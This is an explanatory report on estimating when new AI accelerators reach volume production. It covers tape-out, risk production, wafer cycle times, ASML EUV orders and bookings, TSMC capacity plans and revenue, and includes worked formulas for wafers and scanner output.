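# Equipment orders and foundry capacity as evidence of when new AI chips reach volume production

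## How an AI chip moves from finished design to volume production

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Designers release accelerators in generations, such as Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, and each generation normally does far more computing per chip than the last. The computing power available to AI developers in a given year therefore depends partly on when factories begin making the newest generation in volume.

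Companies rarely say plainly when a new AI chip reaches volume production, but they do publish related evidence. Makers of factory equipment report their orders. Foundries, the companies that manufacture other firms' designs, report revenue and capital spending, and chip designers report inventories and purchase commitments. Each of these signals corresponds to a particular point between a finished design and a running server. Interpreting them requires a fairly exact picture of that path, because the same phrase, especially "in production", can refer to points a year apart.

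### The parts of an accelerator and who makes them

The logic die, which does the computing, is a rectangle of silicon cut from a round wafer 12 inches across. Some accelerators have one large die and others have several. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging process joins the logic and memory into a single unit. Nearly all high-end accelerators use a Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The finished package goes onto a board, and the board goes into a server. In the newest systems, a whole rack of servers works as one machine. Nvidia's Blackwell rack, for example, links 72 GPUs with 36 central processors.

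No single company makes all of this. Nvidia owns no chip factories. In its fiscal 2026 annual report, it named TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. The contractors that assemble and test its final products include Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet. Other designers rely on partners even to develop the chip itself. Google has long worked with Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium accelerator with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

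### From tape-out to working samples

Design work ends at tape-out, when the designer hands the finished layout to the foundry to have photomasks made, one patterned plate for each layer of the chip. A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes roughly six months to produce a finished chip, unless the customer pays heavily for faster production, according to a February 2025 Reuters report relayed by OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*.

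The first chips the factory sends back are called first silicon. They usually come from a few wafers, each with dozens of usable accelerator dies, so the designer receives tens to a few hundred chips. The designer's engineers test whether the chips power up and compute correctly. Those that work well enough become engineering samples. The designer uses these to measure speed and power, and sends some to the companies that write the software and build the servers.

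By June 2026, engineering samples of Jalapeño, an accelerator that OpenAI (2026) unveiled with Broadcom, were running AI models in the lab at the clock speed and power intended for production. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and the manufacturer Celestica contributed boards and racks. TSMC reportedly makes the chip, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI and Broadcom went from concept to tape-out in nine months, compared with the two to three years that the article gives as usual for a chip of this class.

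In the summary points of its Jalapeño announcement, OpenAI described the chip as "developed from design to production in nine months", but further down it gave the nine months as the time from initial design to tape-out. If the usual six months from tape-out to chips applies, Jalapeño taped out no later than about the end of 2025. OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026, so a reader who took "production" in the ordinary sense would have expected the chip in data centres about a year too early.

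Most chips go back for correction at least once. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by a large supplier of chip-design software, only 5% of respondents working on integrated circuits reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was fit for production. The share was 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reported that it was 24% in the survey before that, and had earlier hovered around 30%. Siemens changed how it recruited respondents after the 2022 survey, which may explain some of the long decline, but it used the same method in 2024 and 2026. The 604 participants in 2026 also worked on all kinds of chips, and Nvidia's record could easily be better than theirs. Even so, the base rate favors forecasts that allow time for at least one correction.

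How much time a fault costs depends on where in the chip it lies. An error in the transistors, at the bottom of the stack of layers, means new wafers from the beginning and perhaps another six months. An error in the upper wiring costs less. Factories sometimes hold wafers partway through the process, in a stock known as a wafer bank, which EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, describes in a long article on factory timing. The factory can finish those wafers with corrected masks. At 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, redoing the last 20 layers would take three to four weeks, plus the time to make the masks. (Blackwell went through a mask change in 2024, which Epoch AI credits with fixing its early packaging yields.)

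Qualification testing determines whether a chip can go on sale. The designer runs samples at high and low temperatures and for long periods to estimate how many chips will fail in service. Large customers also test the chips in their own servers. Quantities remain modest, and companies seldom publish them, but a Blackwell-type rack holds 72 GPUs, so ten prototypes use 720. Failures at this stage may come from the die, memory, package, cooling or software, and only some of them require new masks.

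### Risk production and Intel's 18A

A wafer takes months to make, so a company that waits for every test to finish before starting wafers delays production by months. To avoid this delay, it can use risk production, which is low-volume manufacturing before full qualification, with weaker guarantees on yield (the share of chips that work).

In spring 2025, Intel announced risk production on 18A, then its newest process node. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology that a foundry uses for many different chips. Kevin O'Buckley, the head of Intel's foundry services, explained the stage by saying that "we've gotten the technology to a point where we're freezing it". He said Intel still had to scale up from hundreds of units a day to thousands, then to tens and hundreds of thousands (Tom's Hardware, *Intel announces 18A process node has entered risk production*, 2025).

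Intel had made many 18A test wafers before that, but test wafers typically carry several designs each. In risk production, each wafer carries a single product. Customers mostly use the output as engineering or qualification samples. They accept the weaker guarantees because early access can get them to market before competitors. If yield or electrical behaviour falls short as quantities grow, the foundry has to adjust its process and tools again, which delays volume production.

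The announcement was of little use for estimating when an AI chip would reach volume production. Intel did not identify the product on those wafers. Tom's Hardware reasonably inferred that it was Panther Lake, a processor that Intel planned to mass-produce later the same year, but Panther Lake is not an AI accelerator. The milestone also brought Intel close to completing its "five nodes in four years" plan, which counted a node once it was *available* for production. Intel had already cancelled high-volume manufacturing on one of the five, 20A.

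The gap between risk production and volume production varies too. Intel planned to raise 18A output within the year. At TSMC the gap is generally about a year, according to *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, an October 2021 article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. So if we know only that a node has entered risk production, its volume production date is still uncertain by several months, and we don't yet know which chips will use it.

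The term "risk production" also applies to individual chips. On a new node, the first product's engineering samples come out of risk production, but on a mature node the samples come first, and the designer then orders a limited run of wafers while testing continues. The designer carries most of the risk in that second case, because a fault found late can mean scrapping the whole run.

### Volume production and production shipments

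Volume production, also called mass production or high-volume manufacturing, is the sustained manufacture of a qualified product for sale. For a leading accelerator, this means hundreds of thousands of units a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold roughly 680,000 H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024, and that Amazon's Trainium2 rose from 210,000 units in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the fourth. O'Buckley's scale began at hundreds of units a day, which would come to tens of thousands a quarter.

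Output doesn't jump to such levels on the first day. It climbs over a period known as the ramp, partly because the factory starts more wafers and partly because more of each wafer works. Epoch AI uses a simple relation to get from one to the other:

logic wafers needed = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Packaging yield belongs in the formula because a failed package usually takes its logic die and memory with it. If an accelerator uses one large die, 60 dies fit on a wafer, and 97% of packages succeed, then 100,000 accelerators need about 3,400 wafers at a die yield of 50% and about 2,000 at 85%. Those die yields are the bottom and top of Epoch AI's usual range for advanced nodes. The 60 is illustrative, and Epoch AI gives a packaging yield of 95–99% for the mature version of CoWoS. Improving die yield during a ramp can therefore increase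 chip output by about 70% without any extra wafer starts, and outsiders who count only wafers will miss the increase. They will also miss the drop in output when a packaging problem appears.

Deliveries begin some time after volume production starts. In October 2021 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that mass production on its new N3 node would begin in the second half of 2022, but that revenue would follow only in the first quarter of 2023 because the wafers take so long to finish. TSMC books revenue when wafers leave its factories. SemiAnalysis concluded from the revenue date that N3 would miss the 2022 iPhone, even though TSMC had not changed its official date for mass production.

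Production shipments, by contrast, are deliveries of qualified products, not samples, to paying customers. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that it expected Rubin to "commence production shipments" in the second half of fiscal 2027, which runs from about August 2026 to the end of January 2027. That is a much firmer phrase than "in production", but the window is still six months long, and Nvidia could meet it by shipping a single qualified rack.

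### A node's dates are not a chip's dates

The stages above happen more than once for each accelerator. The process node and the chip each go through risk production and a ramp. The memory, the package and the rack each have their own samples, qualification and ramp, often at different companies. An accelerator ships in volume only when the slowest of these is ready. For example, a logic die can be in volume production while the HBM that goes beside it is still in qualification.

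AI accelerators may not use a new node until years after it first ships for revenue, as TSMC's N3 shows. TSMC launched N3 in 2022 and began to ship it for revenue in 2023, to early customers that made phones and personal computers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) explains that Nvidia stayed on 4NP, a process from TSMC's older N5 family, for Blackwell, and moves its accelerators to N3 only with Rubin, in 2026. Google had TPU v7 chips in production on N3 during 2025. The interval between N3's first revenue and the first accelerator on it was therefore about two years for Google and three for Nvidia. The process also changed during that time. The first variant of N3 had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered, so most customers waited for a simpler version, N3E. Rubin uses a later version, N3P.

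Guessing which node a future chip will use is itself risky. When N3 production began, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* said Blackwell would probably use it. Blackwell was made on a different node, so tracking N3 output would not have shown when it entered production.

The rest of the system can limit volume even after the chip is on sale. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin over the whole year because Blackwell's platform and supply chain were more mature.

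### How long the manufacturing steps take

At an advanced node, a wafer spends three to five months in the factory. Yinug (2021), in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a piece for the US Semiconductor Industry Association, put the time from blank wafer to finished wafer at 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, which can involve up to 1,400 steps. Counting mask layers gives a rougher but similar estimate. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, cited by EmbeddedRelated, estimates that fabs take about 1 to 1.5 days per layer. A chip at the 5-nanometre level could have 100 layers, which would take 14 to 21 weeks.

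However, Leachman's layer count assumed no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which lets a factory print some layers with fewer masks. SemiAnalysis estimated that N5 wafers take about three months to process and expected N3 wafers to take much longer. So the time for Blackwell wafers is probably near the short end of Yinug's range, or slightly below it, and the time for Rubin wafers is probably higher in the range.

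Wafers spend most of that time waiting in front of machines, because a fab needs a constant queue to keep its expensive tools busy. Rush orders, or "hot lots", are possible because they can skip the queue. TSMC accepts some at a large premium and without guarantees, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* (2026), a newsletter report from Taipei. A designer can use a hot lot to get a small batch faster than average, which helps with first silicon but does little for volume production.

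Epoch AI assumes that the fab completes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the finished chip is sold (range 8 to 14), and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale (range 6 to 10). Wafer testing and dicing (sawing the wafer into dies) take the one to four weeks in between. Epoch AI uses the packaging date for memory too, because HBM is joined to the logic at that step, although the designer may have bought it earlier.

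To convert these lags into quarters, Epoch AI assumes that sales are spread evenly over a 13-week quarter. A chip sold in the first 10 weeks had its wafer completed in the previous quarter, so 10/13 of the logic, or 77%, belongs to that earlier quarter. The same calculation for packaging gives 8/13, or 62%, which Epoch AI rounds to two-thirds.

These lags are modelling assumptions that Epoch AI took from industry reference material, not from tracking actual chips. Part of that material comes from the same association that published Yinug's figures, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. The two sets of figures can still be combined into one timeline, with the middle of Yinug's range as the central value for a finished wafer.

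| Point on the path | Weeks after wafer start (range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer commits to capacity | about 26 weeks *before* | Culpium |
| Wafer start | 0 | |
| Finished logic wafer | 17 (14–20) | Yinug |
| Packaging begins | 19 (15–24) | Epoch AI: 1–4 weeks of wafer testing and dicing |
| Finished accelerator sold | 27 (22–34) | Epoch AI: 8–14 weeks after the finished wafer |
| Working server | after the sale of the chip | varies with board, rack and site |

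Epoch AI's central estimate of 27 weeks is long compared with other estimates. Culpium gives four to six months for fabrication and packaging together at TSMC, and Yinug gives a maximum of 26 weeks. The trade association ECIA gives four to eight weeks for final assembly and test, so Epoch AI's eight weeks for packaging and later steps is at the top of that range. Some of the difference may arise because Epoch AI counts until the chip is sold, and a finished chip can wait for a buyer. CoWoS packaging is also slower and more complex than ordinary chip packaging. For a single accelerator, the 27-week estimate could easily be wrong by a month.

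Chiam and colleagues reported that wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 would enter the factory from early 2026 to support a large rise in output in the second half of the year, which fits a lag of about six months.

The same timeline can be used to work backwards from a shipment date. If Rubin's production shipments began at the start of Nvidia's stated window, in August 2026, wafer production would have started in late January 2026, and Nvidia would have committed to the capacity around July 2025. If shipments began at the end of the window, wafer production would start in late July 2026. The capacity commitment is easy to leave out. Yinug described the 26 weeks as a *lead time*, the interval from order to delivery, but EmbeddedRelated argues that it is only a cycle time, the interval from blank wafer to finished chip. The distinction matters when capacity is short. In early 2026, TSMC's customers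 had to pay for capacity around six months before manufacturing began, so they had to decide on quantities up to a year before they received any chips.

There is no standard figure for how long the last step takes, from a finished accelerator to a working server. This is partly because the sale can happen at different points in that step. Nvidia delivers its data-centre products as modules, subsystems or complete racks, so it may record revenue from one customer before the boards go into a rack, and from another after the whole rack has passed its tests. Even a complete rack can't do any computing until the buyer has power, cooling and network connections ready.

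## Lithography and other factory equipment orders

The 27 weeks from wafer start to finished accelerator apply only if the factory has room for the wafer. If it doesn't, the foundry has to order more machines a year or more before they can process wafers. Equipment orders are therefore the earliest signal of future production in the supply chain.

Most of the attention goes to ASML because the Dutch company makes all of the world's EUV machines and reports its sales each quarter. Every leading-edge factory needs these machines, called scanners, which project the pattern on a photomask onto the wafer, one layer at a time. A factory also needs hundreds of other tools for etching, coating and inspection, and a shortage of any of them can delay production.

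### From a forecast to the first wafers

A foundry starts planning years ahead, using its customers' forecasts. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it takes more than five years to develop a process, prepare the capacity and ramp it to high volume. TSMC sees its customers' product plans for several years ahead, but applies its own judgement to their combined forecasts. Wei believed that each customer was telling the truth, but said that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. Two chip designers might, for example, both honestly expect to win the same data-centre contract. TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, so that its chips don't end up in inventory.

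The foundry then converts its forecast into a list of machines and places orders. Sterling reported for Reuters in January 2025 that ASML takes around six to 18 months to fill an order. The wait has since grown. ASML (2026) said in July that it already had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027, and by October it was taking many orders for 2028. An order placed in mid-October 2026 for delivery in 2028 would take about 15 to 26 months to fill.

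Next comes installation. TSMC's second factory in Arizona, which will make 3-nanometre chips, is a useful example because so many of its dates are public:

- In January 2026 TSMC moved the start of mass production from 2028 to the second half of 2027, after American customers pressed it to go faster, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).
- By April the building was complete, as Focus Taiwan reported.
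- In July Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the date for moving in equipment.
- In mid-October TSMC was moving in and installing tools, and it expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan. This comes from a Chinese transcript of its earnings call published by 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%*.

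If TSMC keeps to this schedule, the time from the first tools to volume production will be about nine to twelve months. In December, GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) still gave a target of the second half of 2027, which is less precise but consistent with this schedule.

Second-hand reports about the same factory were much less reliable. In November 2025, TrendForce (2025) reported that institutional investors expected equipment installation to be complete in the second quarter of 2026. But in May 2026, according to Reuters' *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*, TSMC planned to start moving tools in during the second half of the year. Someone who took the investors' date and added a few months for qualification would have expected the factory to produce chips around the end of 2026, more than half a year too early.

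Installation and qualification overlap, because a factory tests its first machines while later ones are still arriving. The best-documented case is High-NA, a new type of EUV scanner with wider optics that prints finer features. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, reported in July 2025 that the first production model had left ASML and was being installed, almost certainly at Intel. Intel finished its acceptance tests in December (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*). In these tests, the customer checks that the machine meets its contract under factory-like conditions, which here meant processing 175 wafers an hour and aligning layers to within 0.7 nanometres. If both articles refer to the same machine, acceptance took about five months.

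After a factory accepts a tool, getting a pilot line running usually takes many more months, according to SemiAnalysis, although Intel and ASML nearly eliminated that delay on an earlier High-NA tool by preparing the masks in advance. In July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using High-NA scanners in high-volume manufacturing, a year after the first production model shipped. That one-year gap is at the long end of the Arizona range, but one would expect a new type of scanner to take longer than the standard EUV machines that TSMC has used for years.

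| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order to delivery, early 2025 | 6–18 months | Sterling |
| Order to delivery, ordered October 2026 for 2028 | 15–26 months | Delivery year reported by ASML |
| Delivery to acceptance, new scanner type | about 5 months | van Gerven |
| First tools moved in to volume production | 9–12 months (includes acceptance) | Arizona schedule |
| Wafer start to finished accelerator | about 6 months | Epoch AI and Yinug |

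These steps add up to roughly 21 to 36 months from an order to a finished accelerator under early-2025 conditions, and 30 to 44 months for a machine ordered in October 2026. The totals are for a new factory. A scanner installed in a working factory, next to identical machines running the same process, should need less time at the third and fourth steps. TSMC placed its orders for the Arizona factory long ago, so only the last step has to be added to the official date. If volume production means the start of regular wafer production, as it did when TSMC launched N3, the first accelerators from Arizona's 3-nanometre line would be finished between January and early April 2028.

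Some sources of capacity are much faster than new factories. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work, which skips the order and delivery steps. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. ASML's 2027 slots were almost full by then, so TSMC had probably ordered most of the factory's scanners before announcing it.

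### How many wafers a scanner adds

EUV capacity can be converted into wafers with a simple formula:

wafers per month = tools × wafers per hour × hours per month × availability ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

The last term is there because a wafer goes through a scanner once for each layer that needs EUV. "Wafers per hour" on a data sheet therefore means exposures per hour.

ASML sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The article gives the speed of ASML's current standard model, the NXE:3800E, as 230 wafers an hour. It also reports availability approaching 90% for the High-NA machines, so 90% is a reasonable value for the more mature standard models too. The calculation below uses a 30-day month of 720 hours and assumes 20 exposures for a 3-nanometre-class process, because the number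 varies by node and manufacturers seldom discuss it.

One scanner then makes 230 × 720 × 0.9 ≈ 149,000 exposures a month, enough for about 7,450 wafers at 20 exposures each. Seventeen scanners make about 2.5 million exposures, enough for about 127,000 wafers a month. The estimate rises to 169,000 wafers if each needs 15 exposures and falls to 101,000 if each needs 25.

This is a ceiling because scanners run below their rated speed when a layer needs more light, and they sometimes stand idle while wafers wait at other machines. Actual output could easily be half as much. Not all 17 machines went to logic factories. Logic chipmakers accounted for 54% of ASML's equipment revenue in the quarter and memory makers for 46%. Those figures cover all of ASML's machines, so EUV units may not have split the same way. If they did, about nine went to logic, with a ceiling of roughly 68,000 wafers a month.

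Even so, the estimated capacity far exceeds what accelerators need. Under the same assumptions as before (60 large dies per wafer, 85% die yield and 97% packaging yield), one wafer gives about 49 accelerators. The roughly 680,000 H200 chips that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024 would need about 13,700 wafers, and one scanner at its ceiling could expose about 22,000 wafers in a quarter. If the scanner's output were half that and each package held two dies, as in Blackwell, the same number of accelerators would need two or three scanners. Most leading-edge capacity therefore makes other chips, such as phone chips and central processors. The supply of accelerators depends at least as much on how a foundry divides its wafers among customers as on how many scanners it bought.

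### ASML's third quarter of 2026

ASML reported net sales of €11.7 billion for the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. It sold 121 lithography systems, including 17 EUV machines that brought in €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. Most of the others were older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print the less demanding layers of the same chips. Service and upgrades brought in another €3.3 billion. China accounted for 23% of equipment sales but none of the EUV sales, because export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying those machines.

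ASML described demand well beyond its production plans. The Korea Times' *ASML's strong orders ease fears AI spending boom is running out* (2026) quoted the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as seeing heavy order intake for 2028 and strong interest in placing orders for 2029 "and sometimes even 2030". In July ASML (2026) planned to build about 65 standard EUV systems in 2026 and to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, and it was looking into another 30% for 2028. Those increases would allow about 85 systems in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025. In October the company said the increases would not meet demand in either year. It has started a large expansion in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't be finished until 2029.

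ASML's production plan is useful to a forecaster because the company can't deliver many more EUV machines than it builds. The planned 85 and 110 are therefore approximate upper limits on new scanners for the whole industry in those years, unless ASML finds extra capacity, which it is trying to do. Customers' interest in machines for 2029 and 2030 is weaker evidence, because they have said they want to reserve machines but in most cases have probably not signed for them.

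The split between logic and memory also changes. Memory makers accounted for most of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, as heise's *Lithography systems* reported, but less than half by the third. ASML expects its memory revenue to grow by about 75% in 2026 and its advanced logic revenue by about 25%, so using total revenue to measure logic capacity would overestimate its growth. The memory machines still matter for AI because every accelerator needs HBM, but they ease the shortage of memory rather than of logic chips.

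### ASML no longer publishes quarterly bookings

ASML also published its net bookings, the value of new orders it accepted, for each quarter through the end of 2025. Investors watched this figure most closely. In January 2025 the company announced that it would stop publishing net bookings, and the last figure appeared a year later, when ASML (2026) reported €13.2 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, including €7.4 billion for EUV.

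ASML's reason was that bookings were too "lumpy" and caused excessive swings in its share price. A few customers place very large orders, so signing a contract in early January instead of late December moves a large sum into the next quarter. Bookings had just risen from €2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to €7.1 billion in the fourth, and Sterling attributed the difference mainly to the timing of TSMC's orders. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned at the time that bookings did not necessarily reflect business momentum accurately (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML cautions against euphoria after solid quarter*).

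ASML announced the change on a day when strong bookings had sent its shares up by 7%, which makes it less likely that the company simply wanted to stop publishing a number that sometimes looks bad. The analysts Sterling quoted mostly accepted ASML's explanation. Sara Russo of Bernstein agreed that a single quarter's bookings were a poor guide to the long-term health of the business, but she regretted losing the figure because an average over several quarters had helped investors judge the year ahead.

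A common way to use such data is the book-to-bill ratio, which divides new orders by sales in the same period. A ratio above 1 means that orders are coming in faster than the company is filling them, so sales should rise later. For ASML, the ratio should use machine sales alone, because bookings cover machines while total sales also include about €2 billion a quarter of service and upgrades. ASML (2025) reported bookings of €5.5 billion and €5.4 billion for the second and third quarters of 2025, which gives ratios of 0.99 and 0.97. Dividing by total sales of €7.7 billion and €7.5 billion gives 0.72 in both quarters, which wrongly suggests that the business is shrinking.

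How well did bookings predict what happened next? Three episodes can be checked:

| Bookings | What they suggested | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| €2.6bn in Q3 2024 | A sharp fall in demand | 2025 sales rose by about 15% |
| €5.5bn and €5.4bn in Q2 and Q3 2025 | Flat machine sales | 2026 sales on course to rise by about 36% |
| €13.2bn in Q4 2025 | A boom | The same rise of about 36% |

The first was a false alarm, and the second missed the largest expansion in years. The third was right but came only when the expansion was about to begin. Three episodes at one company aren't enough to estimate a lead time, especially since the last two overlap, but they support Dassen's view that single quarters mislead. Averaging helps with the first case, since the last two quarters of 2024 average €4.9 billion, but it doesn't help with the second.

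Instead of quarterly bookings, ASML now reports its sales forecasts, how full its order book is, and its backlog (total unfilled orders). It argued that the forecasts were a better guide because they draw on discussions with chipmakers about their capacity plans. That was true in 2024, when full-year sales matched the January forecast, but not in 2026. In January 2026, even after receiving the record fourth-quarter orders, ASML forecast sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year. By October its forecast was €44 billion to €45 billion, about 22% higher at the midpoint.

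Michael Roeg, an analyst at Degroof Petercam, thought investors could do without ASML's bookings because the capital spending of TSMC, Intel and Samsung "already tells you enough". That may be true for ASML's revenue, but capital spending is an even less precise measure of lithography capacity than bookings, because it also pays for buildings and every other kind of tool, including testers and packaging machines, which have their own shortages.

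### Why an order does not identify a chip

If ASML published the customer and delivery date for every order, a forecaster could estimate when each foundry's capacity would grow, but couldn't tell which accelerator the foundry would use the new capacity to make.

One reason is that it takes two to three years to get from a scanner order to a finished accelerator, about as long as a chip of this class usually takes to go from concept to tape-out. When the foundry orders the scanner, the design of the chip it will eventually be used to make may hardly exist.

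The same scanner can also work on several nodes and on any product that uses them. In July 2026 ASML said that its logic customers were adding capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nanometres, ramping up 2 nanometres as fast as possible and starting to look at 1.4. One quarter's orders could therefore serve four or five generations of process. TSMC shifts work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre factories, and divides its leading-edge wafers among central processors, GPUs and other AI chips. It normally used to stop expanding a node once it reached its target capacity, so new tools went mainly to new nodes. But it has made an exception for N3, where demand is exceptionally strong. So a large order in 2026 could be for more Rubin chips, more Google TPUs or more phone processors.

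A forecaster who tied Intel's High-NA scanners to its future 14A process would have been wrong about the node, the product and the year. In December 2025 van Gerven expected the scanners to enter manufacturing in 2027, with risk production of 14A. Instead, by July 2026 Intel had begun using them in production on its existing 18A process, for some of its Panther Lake processors. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel had qualified certain 18A layers on both High-NA and standard machines, so either type could print them.

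Orders for new machines also don't include capacity gained by upgrading old ones. Chipmakers can buy upgrades that make installed scanners faster. Many are mainly software, so they need little downtime to install and raise output immediately. ASML's service and upgrade business exceeded its forecast by about €300 million in the second quarter of 2026 and €400 million in the third, largely because of demand for these upgrades.

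New models have a similar effect. ASML's next standard scanner, the NXE:3800F, is due in early 2027 and will process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. In the formula above, that 13% gain has about the same effect as adding two machines to a quarter with 17 deliveries. If every scanner delivered in 2027 were the new model, 30% more units would add 47% more exposures than the 2026 deliveries did. The true figure will be between 30% and 47%, since ASML will presumably still ship some of the current model.

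When a supplier is sold out, its deliveries mostly reflect how much it can build. ASML plans to ship 65 EUV machines in 2026 because that is its production limit. If demand for accelerators doubled tomorrow, ASML's 2027 deliveries would hardly change. A modest fall in demand would also have little effect, because other customers would take the open slots. Deliveries during a shortage are therefore good evidence of how much capacity the industry will add, but poor evidence of how much it wants or what it plans to make.

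### The bullwhip effect and TSMC's changing tool needs

Equipment orders also swing much more than the demand behind them. Economists and supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect. It happens partly because chipmakers order new equipment to cover the growth they expect in demand. A chipmaker with 100 scanners that expects demand to grow by 10% next year would order 10 more. If it then raised its growth forecast to 15%, it would order 15. Its orders would rise by 50%, although the demand it expects next year would be less than 5% higher than before. If it instead lowered the forecast to 5%, its orders would halve from the original 10, even though it would still expect demand to grow.

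Shortages make the swings worse. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need, or to ask earlier. With ordinary components, buyers may place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later. Chipmakers can't do that with EUV scanners because ASML is the only supplier, but several chipmakers can each buy scanners to serve the same final customer. ASML's customers include TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Elon Musk's planned TeraFab, and they can't all win the same accelerator contracts. On TSMC's July call, an analyst asked whether rivals might take more of ASML's slots, a concern that gives every chipmaker a reason to reserve early.

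Some of the interest in 2029 and 2030 may well be of this kind. ASML's price increases from 2027 could also have encouraged customers to order sooner. But Fouquet said that chipmakers had secured a growing number of long-term commitments from their own customers, which would make the chipmakers' equipment orders firmer than in an ordinary boom. Wei expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, but was not sure whether there would be a dip before then. A one-year dip would greatly affect equipment orders, even though it would matter little to TSMC's long-term plans.

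TSMC's estimates of its own needs show how quickly equipment plans can change. In late 2025, the company estimated how many tools it would need to buy to meet customers' demand in 2026. The estimate had grown to 1.5 times the original by the end of the first quarter and 1.9 times by July. Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, gave these figures at the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in September. He added that TSMC was working on nearly 20 factories worldwide, compared with four or five at a time in the past, as reported by 聯合新聞網's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026).

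TSMC's revenue forecast rose much less than the tool estimate. In April the company expected its 2026 sales to grow by more than 30%, and in July by slightly more than 40%. That change raised expected sales by around 8%, while the tool estimate rose 27%, from 1.5 to 1.9. This is consistent with the bullwhip effect, but it isn't a clean test, because TSMC's 2026 sales depend on how much it can make and the extra tools are mostly for later years.

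Capital spending didn't rise as much as the tool estimate either. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, an increase of only about 15% at the midpoint. Some of that increase was inflation, since Wei said TSMC was now paying more for its tools. TSMC hasn't explained the gap. The extra tools may be cheaper types, or TSMC may pay for many of them in 2027. Most likely, though, the 1.9 describes what TSMC would need to satisfy its customers, and suppliers can't deliver that much so soon. Wei had said in April that equipment supply was "very tight", according to Tom's Hardware.

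In July, however, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. Both statements can be true if the plans already allow for what toolmakers can supply. A forecaster should therefore estimate new capacity from the budget and the factory schedules, and treat the 1.9 as a measure of unmet demand. Putting the larger number into the scanner formula would overestimate wafer output, because no one has the machines to make that many wafers.

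## Foundry revenue, capital spending and wafer output by process node

Once a foundry's new machines are running, their output shows up in its accounts. TSMC makes the logic dies for nearly all leading accelerators, and it reports its results more often and in more detail than ASML does. It breaks down revenue by process node and by market, but not by chip.

### What TSMC publishes

TSMC publishes a single revenue figure each month, with no split by node, customer or product. These figures are mainly useful for anticipating the quarterly results. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) lists NT$467.6 billion for July and NT$514.8 billion for August. In July, TSMC had forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6–45.8 billion, with a midpoint of about NT$1,446 billion at its assumed exchange rate. It needed only NT$464 billion in September to reach that midpoint, less than in July or August. A reader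 could therefore tell by 10 September that TSMC would probably beat its forecast, and five weeks later it reported $46.7 billion.

TSMC's monthly revenue fluctuates too much to show the effect of a new node. It fell by 21% in February 2026 and rose by 31% in March. Exchange rates also distort revenue growth. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that third-quarter revenue rose 50.9% on the year in New Taiwan dollars and 41.2% in US dollars.

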